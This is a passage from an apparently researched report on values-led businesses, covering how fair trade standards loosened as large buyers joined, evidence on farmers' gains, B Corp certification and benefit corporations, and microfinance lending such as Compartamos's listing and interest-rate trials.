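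Other rules became looser. Fairtrade's international body, now called Fairtrade International, extended the label from small farms to plantations growing tea, bananas and flowers. It also allowed a version of the label on products such as chocolate bars with as little as 20% fair trade content. In a survey that Jaffee and Howard cite, most consumers saw no difference between this version and the full one.

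Large buyers benefited as the fair trade minimum price for coffee lost real value, but they are harder to blame for this because they did not have to ask for it. The certifiers set the minimum at $1.26 a pound in 1988 and did not link it to inflation, so it began losing value long before Starbucks entered the market. Jaffee and Howard calculate that, despite several increases, its real value had dropped to 96 cents by 2014, and that it would have had to be $2.70 to match its original value.

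Who sits on a certifier's board probably affects how readily it relaxes its rules. Most European certifiers grew out of campaign groups, which kept a say in running them. Transfair USA gave such groups no meaningful role. Nearly all the small and medium-sized companies devoted to fair trade had left it by 2011, which removed more of the people likely to object to weaker rules.

### What farmers gained

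Whether a weaker standard matters depends on how much good the original one did. The best evidence on this comes from coffee in Central America.

*The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn) follows Costa Rica's coffee mills from 1999 to 2014. Certified mills received higher prices and earned more, especially when the world price was below the Fair Trade minimum. Household incomes rose for the owners of coffee farms but not for unskilled workers, including many who pick the coffee, and they fell for the middlemen who trade between farmers and mills. Part of the farm owners' gain therefore came from middlemen in the same region rather than from shoppers abroad.

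*Fair Trade and Free Entry* (De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015) reached a less encouraging conclusion from the records of a group of Guatemalan coffee cooperatives. A guaranteed price above the market price attracts more cooperatives than the label's buyers can supply with orders. Each certified cooperative then sells part of its crop on fair trade terms and the rest at the ordinary price, but it pays for certification either way. In Guatemala, this excess certification used up most of the gain.

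Suppose a fair trade sale brings an extra 20 cents a pound, and certification costs 3 cents for each pound a cooperative grows. A cooperative that sells its whole crop on fair trade terms gains 17 cents a pound. If it can sell only 31% that way, the extra income averages 6.2 cents and the gain is 3.2 cents. New cooperatives have a reason to join until the share falls to 15%, when the extra income just covers the cost. Shoppers pay the same amount throughout, but a growing share of it goes to certification.

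Jaffee and Howard report that small-producer organisations sold an average of 31% of their harvests on fair trade terms in 2011, across all products. The four cooperatives in Raynolds's study had excellent coffee and could sell most of their exports on those terms, so they were probably doing better than most. Such differences may also explain why Costa Rican farmers gained more than Guatemalan ones.

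The Fairtrade premium is small compared with what shoppers spend. Comunicaffe's *Fairtrade businesses lead sustainability push into 2026, says Fairtrade America* (2026) reports that American sales of Fairtrade products exceeded $1 billion in the year to March 2025, and that farmers' organisations earned about $9 million in premiums from American brands in 2024. That is less than a cent per dollar of sales, although farmers may also gain from the minimum price.

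From October 2026, Fairtrade requires cocoa cooperatives in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire to pay 40% of the premium to their members in cash.

### The American split

In 2011 Transfair USA renamed itself Fair Trade USA and announced that it was leaving the international system. It wanted to certify plantations growing any crop, but the international rules still reserved coffee, cocoa, sugar, honey, cotton and rice for small farmers. These crops earned 76% of all fair trade revenue.

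Fair Trade USA's chief executive, Paul Rice, argued that the scheme was shutting out hired farmworkers, whom he called "the poorest of the poor". The Costa Rican results support his argument, since farm owners gained and their workers did not. The international rules were also inconsistent. By 2012 they covered 187,500 plantation workers, and it is hard to see why tea pickers on estates should qualify when coffee pickers on estates do not.

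Critics replied that large companies would move their fair trade purchases from cooperatives to plantations. One estate is easier to deal with than a cooperative of several thousand families, and it can usually supply more uniform beans. Cooperatives were already selling less than a third of their harvests on fair trade terms, so each plantation that joined without bringing new buyers would take sales from them. The Guatemalan study describes the same problem, and plantations would make it worse by adding much larger amounts of supply.

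Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on whether plantation coffee brought new customers to the label or replaced coffee from small farmers. Each company's purchasing records from before and after the split could show which happened.

The split left American shoppers with four competing labels. Fair for Life, from a Swiss organic certifier, had launched in 2006. In 2012 the international system set up Fairtrade America, and Latin American and Caribbean farmers' organisations introduced their own Small Producer Symbol. Jaffee and Howard argue that competitors in this market made standards stricter, whereas Martin's model predicts that new labels lower standards to attract companies. Farmers wrote one of the new standards and did not want to make it easier for plantations to meet. However, the strictest labels have the least money, and few shoppers can tell the labels apart.

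### Company programmes

Several large companies replaced the label with a programme of their own. Starbucks introduced Coffee and Farmer Equity (C.A.F.E.) Practices in 2004, while continuing to sell some fair trade coffee. In 2016 Cadbury's owner, Mondelēz, announced that Dairy Milk would move from the Fairtrade mark to its Cocoa Life programme, with the Fairtrade Foundation staying on as a partner. In 2017 the British supermarket Sainsbury's began selling its own-label tea as "Fairly Traded". Growers' organisations objected because Sainsbury's would control the premium, which they had previously spent as they chose. Nestlé instead moved Kit Kat in Britain and Ireland from Fairtrade to the Rainforest Alliance in 2020. The Fairtrade Foundation said that about 27,000 farmers would together lose some £1.6 million a year in premiums.

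Starbucks's programme shows what a company may keep when it writes its own rules. The table compares the programme with the fair trade terms for coffee that Raynolds describes.

| Term | Fairtrade | C.A.F.E. Practices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where the coffee came from | Required | Required | Copied |
| Outside inspection | Yes | Yes | Copied |
| Environmental rules | Yes | Yes | Copied |
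| Minimum price | $1.25 a pound | None | Dropped |
| Fixed premium for the community | 10 cents a pound | None | Dropped |
| Advance payment on request | Up to 60% | No such right | Dropped |
| Suppliers | Small farmers in democratic groups | Farms of any size | Dropped |
| Who sets the rules | A non-profit body | Starbucks | Changed |

Starbucks kept the parts of fair trade that help a company manage its suppliers and dropped those that give farmers money or bargaining power. Raynolds calls this a shift "from partnership to traceability". A buyer of gourmet coffee has its own reasons to know where every bag came from, so Starbucks might have adopted the first row of the table even if fair trade had never existed.

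Starbucks's own programme, C.A.F.E. Practices, covers far more coffee. The company bought about 8,000 tonnes on fair trade terms, or 6% of its total, so it bought some 133,000 tonnes in all. C.A.F.E. Practices covered most of that, which is more than eight times the fair trade amount. If each tonne did farmers an eighth as much good as a tonne of fair trade coffee, the programme would do as much good overall. Jaffee and Howard accept that a weaker standard can have a large effect at high volume. They add that it can also drive out a stronger one, as Dairy Milk's and Kit Kat's departures from fair trade illustrate.

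Cadbury and Nestlé could leave Fairtrade because its mark was only one way to reassure customers. In Becchetti and colleagues' model, an incumbent partly copies the entrant when customers care enough. An incumbent with a trusted brand can choose which part to copy. After years of telling shoppers that their chocolate was ethical, Cadbury and Nestlé could change how they backed that claim with little risk of losing many customers.

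### Tony's Chocolonely

Tony's also runs a company programme, but with stricter terms than the label it supplements. Its five principles are traceable beans, a higher price, long-term contracts, strong farmers' organisations, and better quality and productivity. It asks rivals to accept all five. In *Farmers finally benefit from sky-high cocoa prices*, Tony's Chocolonely tells what it calls "Big Choco" that there can be "no cherry picking". Starbucks more or less cherry-picked from fair trade.

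Tony's Open Chain counted 22 participating companies in 2024/25, two more than the year before. Besides Albert Heijn and Ben & Jerry's, they include the discount supermarket Aldi, which has renewed its commitment for five years, according to Retail Times. The volume of cocoa rose by 52% in a year, from 17,690 to 26,843 tonnes. It is unclear whether this growth will continue, because the impact report gives two figures for the following season's orders, 21,100 tonnes (a fall of about a fifth) and 30,700 tonnes (a rise of about a seventh).

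The programme itself reports its results for farmers. At the three cooperatives that have worked with it longest, 40.6% of farmers earned a living income, up significantly on the previous year. Tony's Open Chain found a child labour rate of 4% in its longest-standing cooperatives and 13% in newer ones. The gap may mean that the programme reduces child labour over time, but Tony's may also have started with cooperatives that had less of it. The newer cooperatives' rates over the next five years will be better evidence, because they can be compared with the same cooperatives' starting rates.

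The fall in cocoa prices has widened the gap that Tony's must cover. Barston reports that governments cut farmers' pay by 30% in Ghana and 60% in Côte d'Ivoire. Fairtrade considers €2.68 a kilo enough for a typical Ivorian farmer to live on, but the official farm-gate price is €1.82 (Ingredients Network, *Fairtrade releases new living income prices for farmers*, 2026), about €860 a tonne less.

Tony's Chocolonely makes little profit. Kennedy's Confection's *Tony's Chocolonely reports revenue growth and expansion of ethical cocoa sourcing* gives revenue of €240 million for the year to September 2025 and an operating profit of €0.2 million, less than a tenth of a percent of revenue. The company has shown that a chocolate maker can pay farmers more and survive, but not yet that it can do so while earning what Nestlé's shareholders would expect.

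As cocoa became cheaper, Tony's urged rival brands not to cut their prices. Its British marketing head told The Grocer that cheap chocolate comes at the expense of cocoa farmers. The company also has a commercial interest in the appeal, because lower prices from rivals would make its own bars look expensive. Higher chocolate prices would help farmers only if manufacturers passed the money on.

On the evidence so far, companies will join Tony's programme but seldom build anything as demanding themselves. The 2025 *Cocoa Barometer*, a review by campaign groups, found that Tony's Open Chain was the only programme in the industry using all three kinds of practice that the groups consider essential to a living income, according to Retail Times. The German chocolate maker Ritter Sport has also committed to higher prices, DW reports, but the largest manufacturers have not followed.

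### How much of the market

Fair trade's market share varies greatly by product and country. Yumda's *Sales of Fairtrade products rise to 2.9 billion euros* gives these shares for Germany in 2024.

| Product | Fairtrade share of German market |
|---|---|
| Coffee | 5.3% |
| Bananas | 16% |
| Cocoa | Just under 21% |

Coffee was the label's first product and still has the lowest share of the three. In the United States and Britain, the label had about 3% of the coffee market when Raynolds wrote. British sales have kept growing slowly since the large brands left. Fairtrade (2024) reports that volumes rose by 5% for coffee, 2% for tea and 1% for bananas in 2024. Switzerland spends the most per person, at 119 francs in 2025, according to Fairtrade's *Jahresbericht 2025*.

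The total is larger but still modest when rival labels are included. FiBL's *The State of Sustainable Markets 2025* reports that certified farms of every kind, including organic ones, covered almost 10% of the world's farmland for eight major crops in 2023.

Companies bought nearly 32,000 tonnes of cocoa at Fairtrade's living income price in 2024/25, according to Fairtrade International's *Annual Report 2025*. This was up 60% in a year but still less than 1% of the world harvest. Germany alone bought 89,000 tonnes of Fairtrade cocoa in 2024, so most companies that pay for the label still do not pay the price that Fairtrade says farmers need.

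## Benefit corporations and certified B Corps

Since 2007, the American nonprofit B Lab has certified companies as B Corps if they pass its assessment of how they treat workers, customers, communities and the environment. This certification applies to the company, whereas Fairtrade certifies products, so Nestlé could put the Fairtrade mark on one chocolate bar and buy the rest of its cocoa as before. B Lab has also campaigned for laws that create a new type of company, the benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

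B Lab's *B Corp Turns 20* (2026) reports more than 10,700 certified B Corps in 104 countries and benefit corporation laws in 51 jurisdictions. Tony's Chocolonely is a certified B Corp.

### A certificate and a legal form

A company can have B Corp certification, the legal form of a benefit corporation, or both. *B Corp Certification and Its Impact on Organizations Over Time* (Villela, Bulgacov and Morgan, 2019) describes B Lab's original requirements for certification. A company had to score at least 80 out of 200 on questions about its conduct, supply documents to support a sample of its answers, and amend its articles to require directors to consider people other than shareholders. It then paid an annual fee of $500 to $50,000, depending on its size, and renewed the certificate every three years.

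The benefit corporation is a legal form created by state law. Ordinary Delaware corporate law gives directors limited freedom to put other people's interests ahead of shareholders'. During the takeover battles of the 1980s, Delaware courts briefly let boards protect groups other than shareholders, then ruled that such decisions had to benefit shareholders too, as *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) recounts.

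In 2013 Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC). According to Chen and Mezzanotti's *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (2026), a PBC's founders must name at least one public benefit in the company's charter. The directors must then balance that benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of anyone the company materially affects.

| | Certified B Corp (original rules) | Delaware PBC |
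|---|---|---|
| Who grants the status | B Lab | The state |
| Main requirement | 80 points out of 200, and amended articles | A stated public benefit that directors must balance with profit |
| Outside checks | B Lab reviews documents and audits 10% of companies a year | None |
| Reporting | A public profile on B Lab's website | A report to shareholders every two years |
| Who can enforce it | B Lab, through the certificate; shareholders, in court | Shareholders, in court |

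Delaware law does not specify how directors should strike the balance. Suppose a chocolate company's stated benefit is to raise cocoa farmers' incomes. Its directors could spend $1 million a year on paying higher prices for cocoa, or $10,000, and call either amount a balance. A shareholder who disagreed could sue, but the farmers could not. Many other states require more. The Cato Institute wrote in 2014 that the typical law required a benefit corporation to report on its performance against an independent standard.

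A Delaware company can write stricter terms into its charter, but Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found that the charters of some listed public benefit corporations contain weak commitments. Dammann suggests that these companies' law firms had little experience with the form.

Giving directors more freedom does not by itself make a company behave better. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2025) studied a Nevada law that loosened directors' obligations to shareholders. The affected companies made worse acquisitions, and their environmental and social performance declined. Unlike PBCs, these companies had not chosen a public mission, so the result may not apply to firms whose founders and investors want one.

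### Why companies sought certification

The most detailed research on competitors and B Corps is about how established companies influenced the B Corps. In *Good Corp, Bad Corp, and the Rise of B Corps*, Kim and Schifeling (2022) sorted the 514 companies that B Lab had certified by 2011 by industry. They tested whether more companies became B Corps in industries where large corporations put shareholders first, and in industries where large corporations advertised their social responsibility.

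Both turned out to be true. The table shows how much the expected number of new B Corps rose when each measure was one standard deviation higher.

| What large companies in the industry did | Increase in new B Corps |
|---|---|
| Laid off workers in large numbers | 14% |
| Bought back their own shares | 14% |
| Paid executives far more than workers | 24% |
| Had a reputation for responsibility | 35% |
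| Registered trademarks with sustainability wording | 21% |
| Bought firms that specialised in sustainability | 23% |

The result for share buybacks disappeared when Kim and Schifeling included all six measures at once, but the others held.

The companies' own explanations fit this pattern. About 57% said they wanted to oppose or change ordinary business, and 56% said they wanted to prove that their commitment was genuine. A company that gave one of these reasons was much less likely to give the other. One company complained about businesses that "talk the talk", and others wanted to stand out from "greenwash".

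Most of the variation was between industries, so something else about an industry, such as having customers who care about ethics, could have produced both the corporate advertising and the B Corps. Kim and Schifeling adjusted for boycotts, shareholder campaigns and employees' political donations, and found much the same when they compared industries within one sector. These checks make such an explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

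Kim and Schifeling measured how incumbents influenced the companies that certified. They did not test whether competitors behaved any better afterwards. Many of the certified companies were not new to their markets, since they averaged 7.6 years old when B Lab certified them.

### Whether competitors improved

No study appears to have shown that competitors behave better because a company became a certified B Corp or a public benefit corporation. *How do B Corps interact with their stakeholders* reports some evidence that B Corps draw other businesses into the movement, but these are partners that already share their aims.

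The nearest evidence concerns social responsibility programmes in general. Singapore Management University's *Corporate social responsibility programmes have ripple effects* (2018) describes research on more than 3,000 listed American companies. The researchers compared companies whose shareholders narrowly passed a social responsibility proposal with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected one. The outcome of such a close vote is nearly random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Competitors of the companies that passed a proposal later adopted similar practices.

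This is good evidence that large companies copy one another, but the companies that moved first were ordinary corporations whose shareholders had voted for a change. Most B Corps are small, and a listed company may watch them less closely than it watches rivals of its own size.

Some incumbents have joined the movement. Danone, the French food company, earned 30% of its revenue from certified subsidiaries in 2020 and adopted the French equivalent of the benefit corporation. Activist shareholders then ousted its chief executive, faulting his focus on sustainability, according to Kim and Schifeling. Danone nonetheless went on to certify the whole group. The Brazilian cosmetics company Natura, itself a B Corp, bought its American competitor Avon and turned it into a benefit corporation. Few values-led entrants could afford to change a rival by buying it.

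B Lab says that around 300,000 companies manage their impact with its tools, but a company can fill in a questionnaire without changing its conduct. B Lab also estimates that global warming by 2100 would be 0.5°C lower if every business adopted environmental practices at the rate B Corps do. That estimate assumes that other businesses would follow B Corps, which is in doubt.

### What certification did to the companies

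B Lab's assessment is supposed to show companies where they could improve. Villela and colleagues followed four small and medium-sized Brazilian companies that had helped establish the B Corp movement there. All four scored well, but none made a plan to raise its score. Their founders mainly wanted a better reputation with investors, clients and consumers. Companies this committed may have had less to fix than most, but certification appears to have rewarded what they already did and changed little.

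Certification may also cost companies more than it brings in. Arikan and Tosun (2023), in *Signaling Authentic Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Performance*, compared British companies before and after certification with similar companies that never certified. Private companies became less profitable relative to the uncertified ones after certifying, so a competitor looking at their accounts would see little reason to do the same.

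Certification seems to go with fuller reporting. David Lucas of Syracuse University used software to analyse the annual reports that benefit corporations filed in Minnesota from 2016 to 2022. He chose Minnesota because it is the only state that effectively enforces the duty to report, according to Connor (2023), in *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*. Certified companies wrote the most extensive reports, followed by uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab, and then the rest. Lucas argues that without an outside body such as B Lab, the legal form can easily become empty signalling. But companies that take reporting seriously may also be more likely to seek certification.

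Of the 7,598 companies that had obtained B Corp certification by the end of 2022, 1,849 (24%) no longer held it, according to *Durability of the B Corp Certification* (Steiner, Faifman and colleagues, 2025). About 70% of those 1,849 were still in business, so roughly one in six of all the companies ever certified had dropped the certificate and kept trading.

Steiner and colleagues report that fewer companies have been leaving over time and take this as a sign of durability. The recent figures probably overstate how well the scheme retains companies, because the number of certified companies more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, and a company that joined in 2021 would not have faced its first renewal until 2024. Some companies also leave to save the fee or because they think the standard is too weak, so leaving does not necessarily mean that a company has lowered its own standards.

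In *Losing Their Religion*, Cao (2020) studied which companies give up their certification, using data on all 2,026 companies that B Lab had certified in the United States by 2019. Companies were less likely to drop out if their area or industry had few other B Corps. Cao attributes this partly to the certificate doing more for a company's reputation when it is rare. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes to make certification an industry norm, because the certificate would lose some of its commercial value as it spread.

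### What investors make of the legal form

Economists expected public benefit corporations (PBCs) to struggle to raise money, because their directors can spend investors' money on goals other than profit. Chen and Mezzanotti tested this with records of every PBC in Delaware. By the end of 2024 there were more than 6,000, about 1% of the corporations founded in the state since 2013. New registrations peaked at around 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 in 2023.

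Within three years of founding, 11.2% of PBC startups had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6% of ordinary startups. Some of these PBCs had converted from ordinary corporations. When Chen and Mezzanotti excluded the converted companies and compared companies founded in the same year, PBCs were still ahead by 2.9 percentage points.

Among companies that both converted to benefit corporations and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first investment or later, when the investors could usually have blocked the change. This timing suggests that investors don't just put up with the form because the best startups happen to choose it.

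Chen and Mezzanotti think the main reason is what the investors themselves want. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after they had raised a fund with social aims. More than 20 states have restricted how far public pension funds, which supply much of the money for venture capital, may consider anything but financial returns. After a state did this, the share of its venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with a national average of about 1.2%. If PBCs were better investments, restricting pension funds' use of nonfinancial criteria should not have reduced that share.

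These investors give values-led founders an advantage that rivals might also want. But a rival could adopt the form without changing much else, because Delaware law requires so little. Several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are now PBCs. Chen and Mezzanotti found that PBCs were more likely than other startups to patent green technology, though not to patent more overall. They leave open whether PBCs generally do what they promise.

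### After a sale or a stock listing

A commitment is easiest to keep while the founders own the company. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was certified by B Lab in 2012 and listed its shares in 2015. To stay certified, it had to become a benefit corporation, which in Delaware then required the votes of two-thirds of its shares. In 2017, while activist investors were complaining about Etsy's costs, its board replaced the chief executive. Later that year, Etsy decided against becoming a benefit corporation and let its certification lapse. It continued its environmental work, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries.

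Allbirds, which began as a shoe company, converted to a PBC in 2016 and kept that form when it listed in 2021. This seems to be usual, as Chen and Mezzanotti found that no venture-backed PBC had changed back to an ordinary corporation before or around its listing. The years after a listing are a harder test. Allbirds' shares lost more than 90% of their value within three years of its listing, and shareholders in that position may want directors to think only about money. Delaware has made it easier for them to drop the PBC form. Switching into or out of it at first required the votes of 90% of the shares, then two-thirds from 2015, and a simple majority since 2020.

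When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the sale agreement protected Ben & Jerry's social mission in a different way, by making an independent board responsible for it. In 2012 Ben & Jerry's became the first subsidiary of a listed company to be certified by B Lab. It also joined Tony's cocoa programme under Unilever's ownership.

Unilever was less tolerant of the brand's politics. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. In a 2024 lawsuit, Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of blocking its statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying the brand had lost its independence. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company,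 which said the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board no longer met the criteria to serve.

The agreement preserved some of Ben & Jerry's costly practices for 25 years, longer than most commitments in this field have existed. But the agreement predates B Lab, so it is weak evidence of what certification can do.

### The quarrel over large companies

B Lab began admitting subsidiaries of large corporations in 2012 and wrote special rules for multinationals between 2016 and 2018. Kim and Schifeling thought B Lab had handled the admission of these companies well. It relaxed some rules, for instance by giving multinationals more time to bring in newly acquired businesses, and tightened others, such as the checks on their performance. Kim told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that fair trade and organic farming had let their standards slip to grow, whereas B Corps had taken a middle path.

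In 2022, B Lab certified Nespresso, the coffee company owned by Nestlé. More than 30 B Corps and business groups protested in an open letter that cited child labour and wage theft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B Corp certification process questioned from inside its ranks* (2023). Nespresso had scored 84, just above the minimum of 80, but shoppers saw the same logo on its products as on those of Dr. Bronner's, an American soap company that signed the letter. Dr. Bronner's had a score of 206.7, the highest on record, according to Retail Brew's *Why Dr. Bronner’s is dropping its coveted B Corp certification* (2025).

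Dr. Bronner's gave up its B Corp certificate in 2025. It had wanted B Lab to make large companies certify all their major supply chains, because farms and factories abroad do far more harm than a head office. In its statement, the company said that the certificate had been "compromised" and that keeping it would contradict its mission. It then set up a stricter scheme, Purpose Pledge, which 14 other companies had joined when the BBC interviewed its chief executive for *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*. The BBC also reported that Scrumbles, a British pet food company, gave up its certificate in 2025 and donated its £8,500 fee to charity. Nespresso defended its own certificate, saying it reflected a rigorous assessment and a long commitment to coffee farmers.

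Under the points system, a company could make up for poor treatment of its suppliers with good scores elsewhere. New standards, which B Lab published in April 2025, end this by setting minimum requirements that a company must meet in each of seven areas, including human rights, fair work and climate action. Independent auditors check the results, and the company must keep improving after it is certified.

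This is an exception to the pattern in fair trade, where certifiers loosened their rules as large companies joined. The protest cannot have started the revision. Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification* (2025) reports that B Lab's consultation began in December 2020, and Nespresso was certified more than a year later. The protest may still have influenced the details, although the head of B Lab in Britain denied that the new rules were a response to large companies joining. B Lab also restructured the standards partly so that companies in the European Union could comply with new consumer protection rules by September 2026.

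Few companies have yet certified under the revamped B Corp standards. The first nine did so in June 2026, according to BusinessGreen's *First companies certified under revamped B Corp standards* (2026), and Sillitoe (2026), in *New chapter for B Corp*, counted 20 in Britain by September. Large companies can qualify too. The cosmetics multinational L'OCCITANE Group announced in September that several of its businesses had done so. The requirements rise in stages after certification, so the hardest ones do not yet apply to any of these companies.

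## Ethical banks, microfinance and responsible investment

Banks and investors can try to change other businesses as well as their own. Microfinance lenders set out to serve people whom ordinary banks turned away. Ethical banks refuse to finance businesses they consider harmful, and responsible investors choose shares partly by how companies behave. The evidence on microfinance is the most detailed, and one large lender let economists vary its interest rates at random.

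### Small loans to poor borrowers

In the early 1970s, most experts thought that only heavily subsidised banks could lend to poor people. *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009) describes how state banks in poor countries charged very low interest and made little effort to collect repayments. Pioneers such as Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, led by the economist Muhammad Yunus, lent small sums without collateral, mostly to women with small businesses. Borrowers formed groups whose members guaranteed one another's loans, and defaulters could expect no more credit. The top lenders reported that 98% or more of their loans were repaid.

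These lenders showed other banks that poor customers repay, but small loans remained expensive to administer. If a loan costs $50 a year to make and collect, the lender needs 25% interest to cover that cost on a $200 loan but only 5% on a $1,000 loan. A high interest rate therefore does not prove that a lender has abandoned its mission. In data from 2002 to 2004, Cull and colleagues found that the typical nonprofit lender charged 25% a year after inflation, compared with 13% at the typical microfinance bank, which made much larger loans.

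In the 1980s and 1990s, donors began urging lenders to become profitable. They argued that subsidies made lenders inefficient and would never be large enough to reach everyone who needed credit. They also thought poor people could afford high rates, since many already paid moneylenders more than 100% a year. Lenders that took this advice raised their rates and looked for private investors.

### The Compartamos listing

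Compartamos began in 1990 as a nonprofit lender in southern Mexico, funded by grants. It later became a company, and by 2007 it had more than 800,000 customers, up from 60,000 in 2000. In April 2007 its owners sold 30% of its shares on the stock market. Investors asked for 13 times as many shares as were on sale, and the company was soon worth $1.6 billion. The owners had paid about $6 million for their shares between 1998 and 2000, according to CGAP (2007), a donor group that had helped to fund Compartamos.

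Borrowers were paying 94% a year, including tax, when the shares went on sale. Yunus, whose Grameen Bank charged 20%, said he was shocked. He told BusinessWeek that microcredit "was created to fight the money lender, not to become the money lender" (interview reposted as NextBillion's *Online Extra*, 2007).

Carlos Danel, who founded Compartamos with Carlos Labarthe, replied that the rates were appropriate for the product and had fallen by 30% in six years. He and some early investors argued that profits let the bank reach more people than a charity could. In *A Letter to Our Peers*, Danel and Labarthe said they believed that "economic value is a consequence of social value". They said their aim was to let others hold them to their beliefs, not to change their critics' minds.

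Profit explains only part of Compartamos's high interest rate. Nearly a quarter of the bank's interest revenue was profit in 2005. If the share was similar in 2007, giving up all its profit would have cut the rate from 94% to about 70%. Other Mexican lenders were expensive too. *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (Karlan and Zinman, 2013) places Compartamos's prices near the middle of a market that included both nonprofit and commercial lenders.

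The listing itself did little to expand lending. MFTransparency's *What Do IPOs Bring to Microfinance* points out that the owners sold existing shares, so Compartamos received no new money. It had already grown quickly by reinvesting its profits. The original nonprofit, the American charity Accion and the World Bank's investment arm together owned about 68% of the company, so much of the gain went to organisations with a public purpose. But Baron (2008), in *Social Entrepreneurship Banco Compartamos*, reports that executives received $150 million of the $450 million raised. Most of the buyers were mainstream investors, according to CGAP, and they had less reason than the sellers to accept lower profits for the borrowers' sake.

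Reaching more borrowers is a good defence of high profits only if the loans help them. Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Microcredit Impacts*, tested whether they do by randomly choosing where Compartamos would expand its lending, which carried an annual interest rate of 110%. They surveyed more than 16,000 households an average of about 27 months later. Across 37 outcomes, including income, spending and well-being, they found no evidence that the loans had transformed people's lives, though some estimates were too imprecise to rule out sizeable effects.

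Compartamos's parent company has kept growing. Gentera (2026) reports that it served 6.5 million people in 2025 and earned a 24.9% return on equity. Its loans in Mexico and Peru yielded 56.3% in the last quarter. The 94% yield of 2007 is not directly comparable, because it included tax and covered only Mexico. In Mexico, lending to individuals grew by about a third during the year, while group lending grew by 6%.

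### Did microfinance lenders drift?

Researchers cannot easily check how poor a lender's customers are, so they use average loan size and the share of women borrowers as proxies. Poorer people tend to take smaller loans, and microfinance pioneers made a point of lending to women, so a rising average loan or a falling share of women may be a sign of mission drift. Both measures are imperfect. For example, the average loan can also rise because existing customers' businesses grow and they borrow more.

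The table gives median figures from the 346 lenders in *Microfinance Meets the Market*.

| | All nonprofit lenders | Profitable nonprofit lenders | Microfinance banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loan, as a share of a poor household's income | 48% | 60% | 224% |
| Women among borrowers | 85% | 86% | 52% |
| Interest rate after inflation | 25% | 26% | 13% |

Profitable nonprofits looked much more like other nonprofits than like banks, which served a different market. This suggests that lenders could cover their costs without giving up poorer customers. But the figures cover only one point in time, so they cannot show whether the banks had moved away from poor borrowers or had never served them.

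The same is true of an earlier study, Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch's *Financial Performance and Outreach*, which compared 124 lenders in 49 countries by lending method. Village banks, in which each branch forms one large borrowing group, made loans averaging about $150, and 88% of their customers were women. Lenders that dealt with customers individually made loans averaging $1,220, and 46% of their customers were women. Only the lenders to individuals made a profit on average. Grameen and BancoSol, a Bolivian pioneer, had both moved from group to individual lending by then, as one would expect if lenders drift toward customers who are cheaper to serve.

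To see drift directly, researchers need to follow lenders over time. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, did this with 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. Their reasoning starts from how a lender makes money. Leaving out deposits and risk, its profit per customer is the interest margin times the loan, minus the cost of serving the customer. Rearranged, this gives

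average loan = (profit per customer + cost per customer) ÷ interest margin.

A lender with a 25% margin and costs of $60 per customer must lend $300 on average to earn $15 from each. To earn $40, it must raise the average loan to $400 or cut its costs by $25 per customer.

The data fit this reasoning. Average loans were larger where lenders had higher profit per customer or higher costs, and costs mattered more. Yet the average loan across lenders did not rise, even though incomes per person in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Older lenders did not make larger loans than young ones. Group and rural lending increased, while lenders' preference for female borrowers weakened slightly.

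This is good evidence against drift across the industry, but a few large lenders could change a great deal without much effect on the average. The sample also includes only lenders that paid for a credit rating, usually to attract outside funding. Mersland and Strøm conclude that lenders worried about drift should focus on cutting costs. California's organic farmers had less chance to cut theirs because land prices were high.

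### What competition did to lenders and borrowers

*Banks and Microbanks* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2013) found that microfinance lenders made smaller loans and lent more to women in countries with more bank branches. The pattern was clearest among those that relied on commercial funding and lent to individuals, whose customers banks were most likely to want. These lenders seem to have responded to competition by looking for poorer customers whom the banks still ignored. Nonprofit hospitals responded differently to for-profit competitors, moving toward profitable work such as heart surgery.

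The evidence is not conclusive, because the study counts bank branches by country and cannot show whether a bank and a microfinance lender were on the same street. Countries with many branches may also differ in other ways that help lenders reach poor women. Cull and colleagues tested several such explanations, including stricter regulation, and found little support for them.

Competition between microfinance lenders worked out less well for borrowers. *Banks and Microbanks* reviews a study of Uganda by McIntosh and colleagues (2005), which found that repayment rates fell where the most new lenders arrived. Some customers borrowed from the old lender and the new one at the same time, and neither lender could see their total debt. Repayment did not fall in districts with better-educated borrowers. Food companies do not face quite this problem, because a shopper who buys two brands of fair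 trade coffee does not put either seller at risk.

The best test of whether lenders copy a better offer comes from Compartamos itself. In May 2007, weeks after the listing, it cut its rates by about 20 percentage points in half of 80 Mexican regions and by about 10 points in the other half. Karlan and Zinman assigned the regions to the two groups at random. The regions with the larger cut had about 15% more new loans a month over the next 29 months. Compartamos then kept the lower rates. A trial of this size was probably planned before the shares went on sale, so Yunus's criticism probably didn't prompt it.

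To see how competitors responded, Compartamos staff arranged for people to pose as customers and ask rival lenders for a loan of 4,000 pesos, once before the cuts and again about a year or more later. Rivals did not cut their rates more where Compartamos had cut its own more, and if anything they charged slightly more there. Credit records show no sign that the rivals had lost borrowers, which may explain why. Similarly, Derenoncourt and Weil's payroll records showed that when large American retailers raised their minimum pay, other local employers could still fill their jobs and barely changed their wages.

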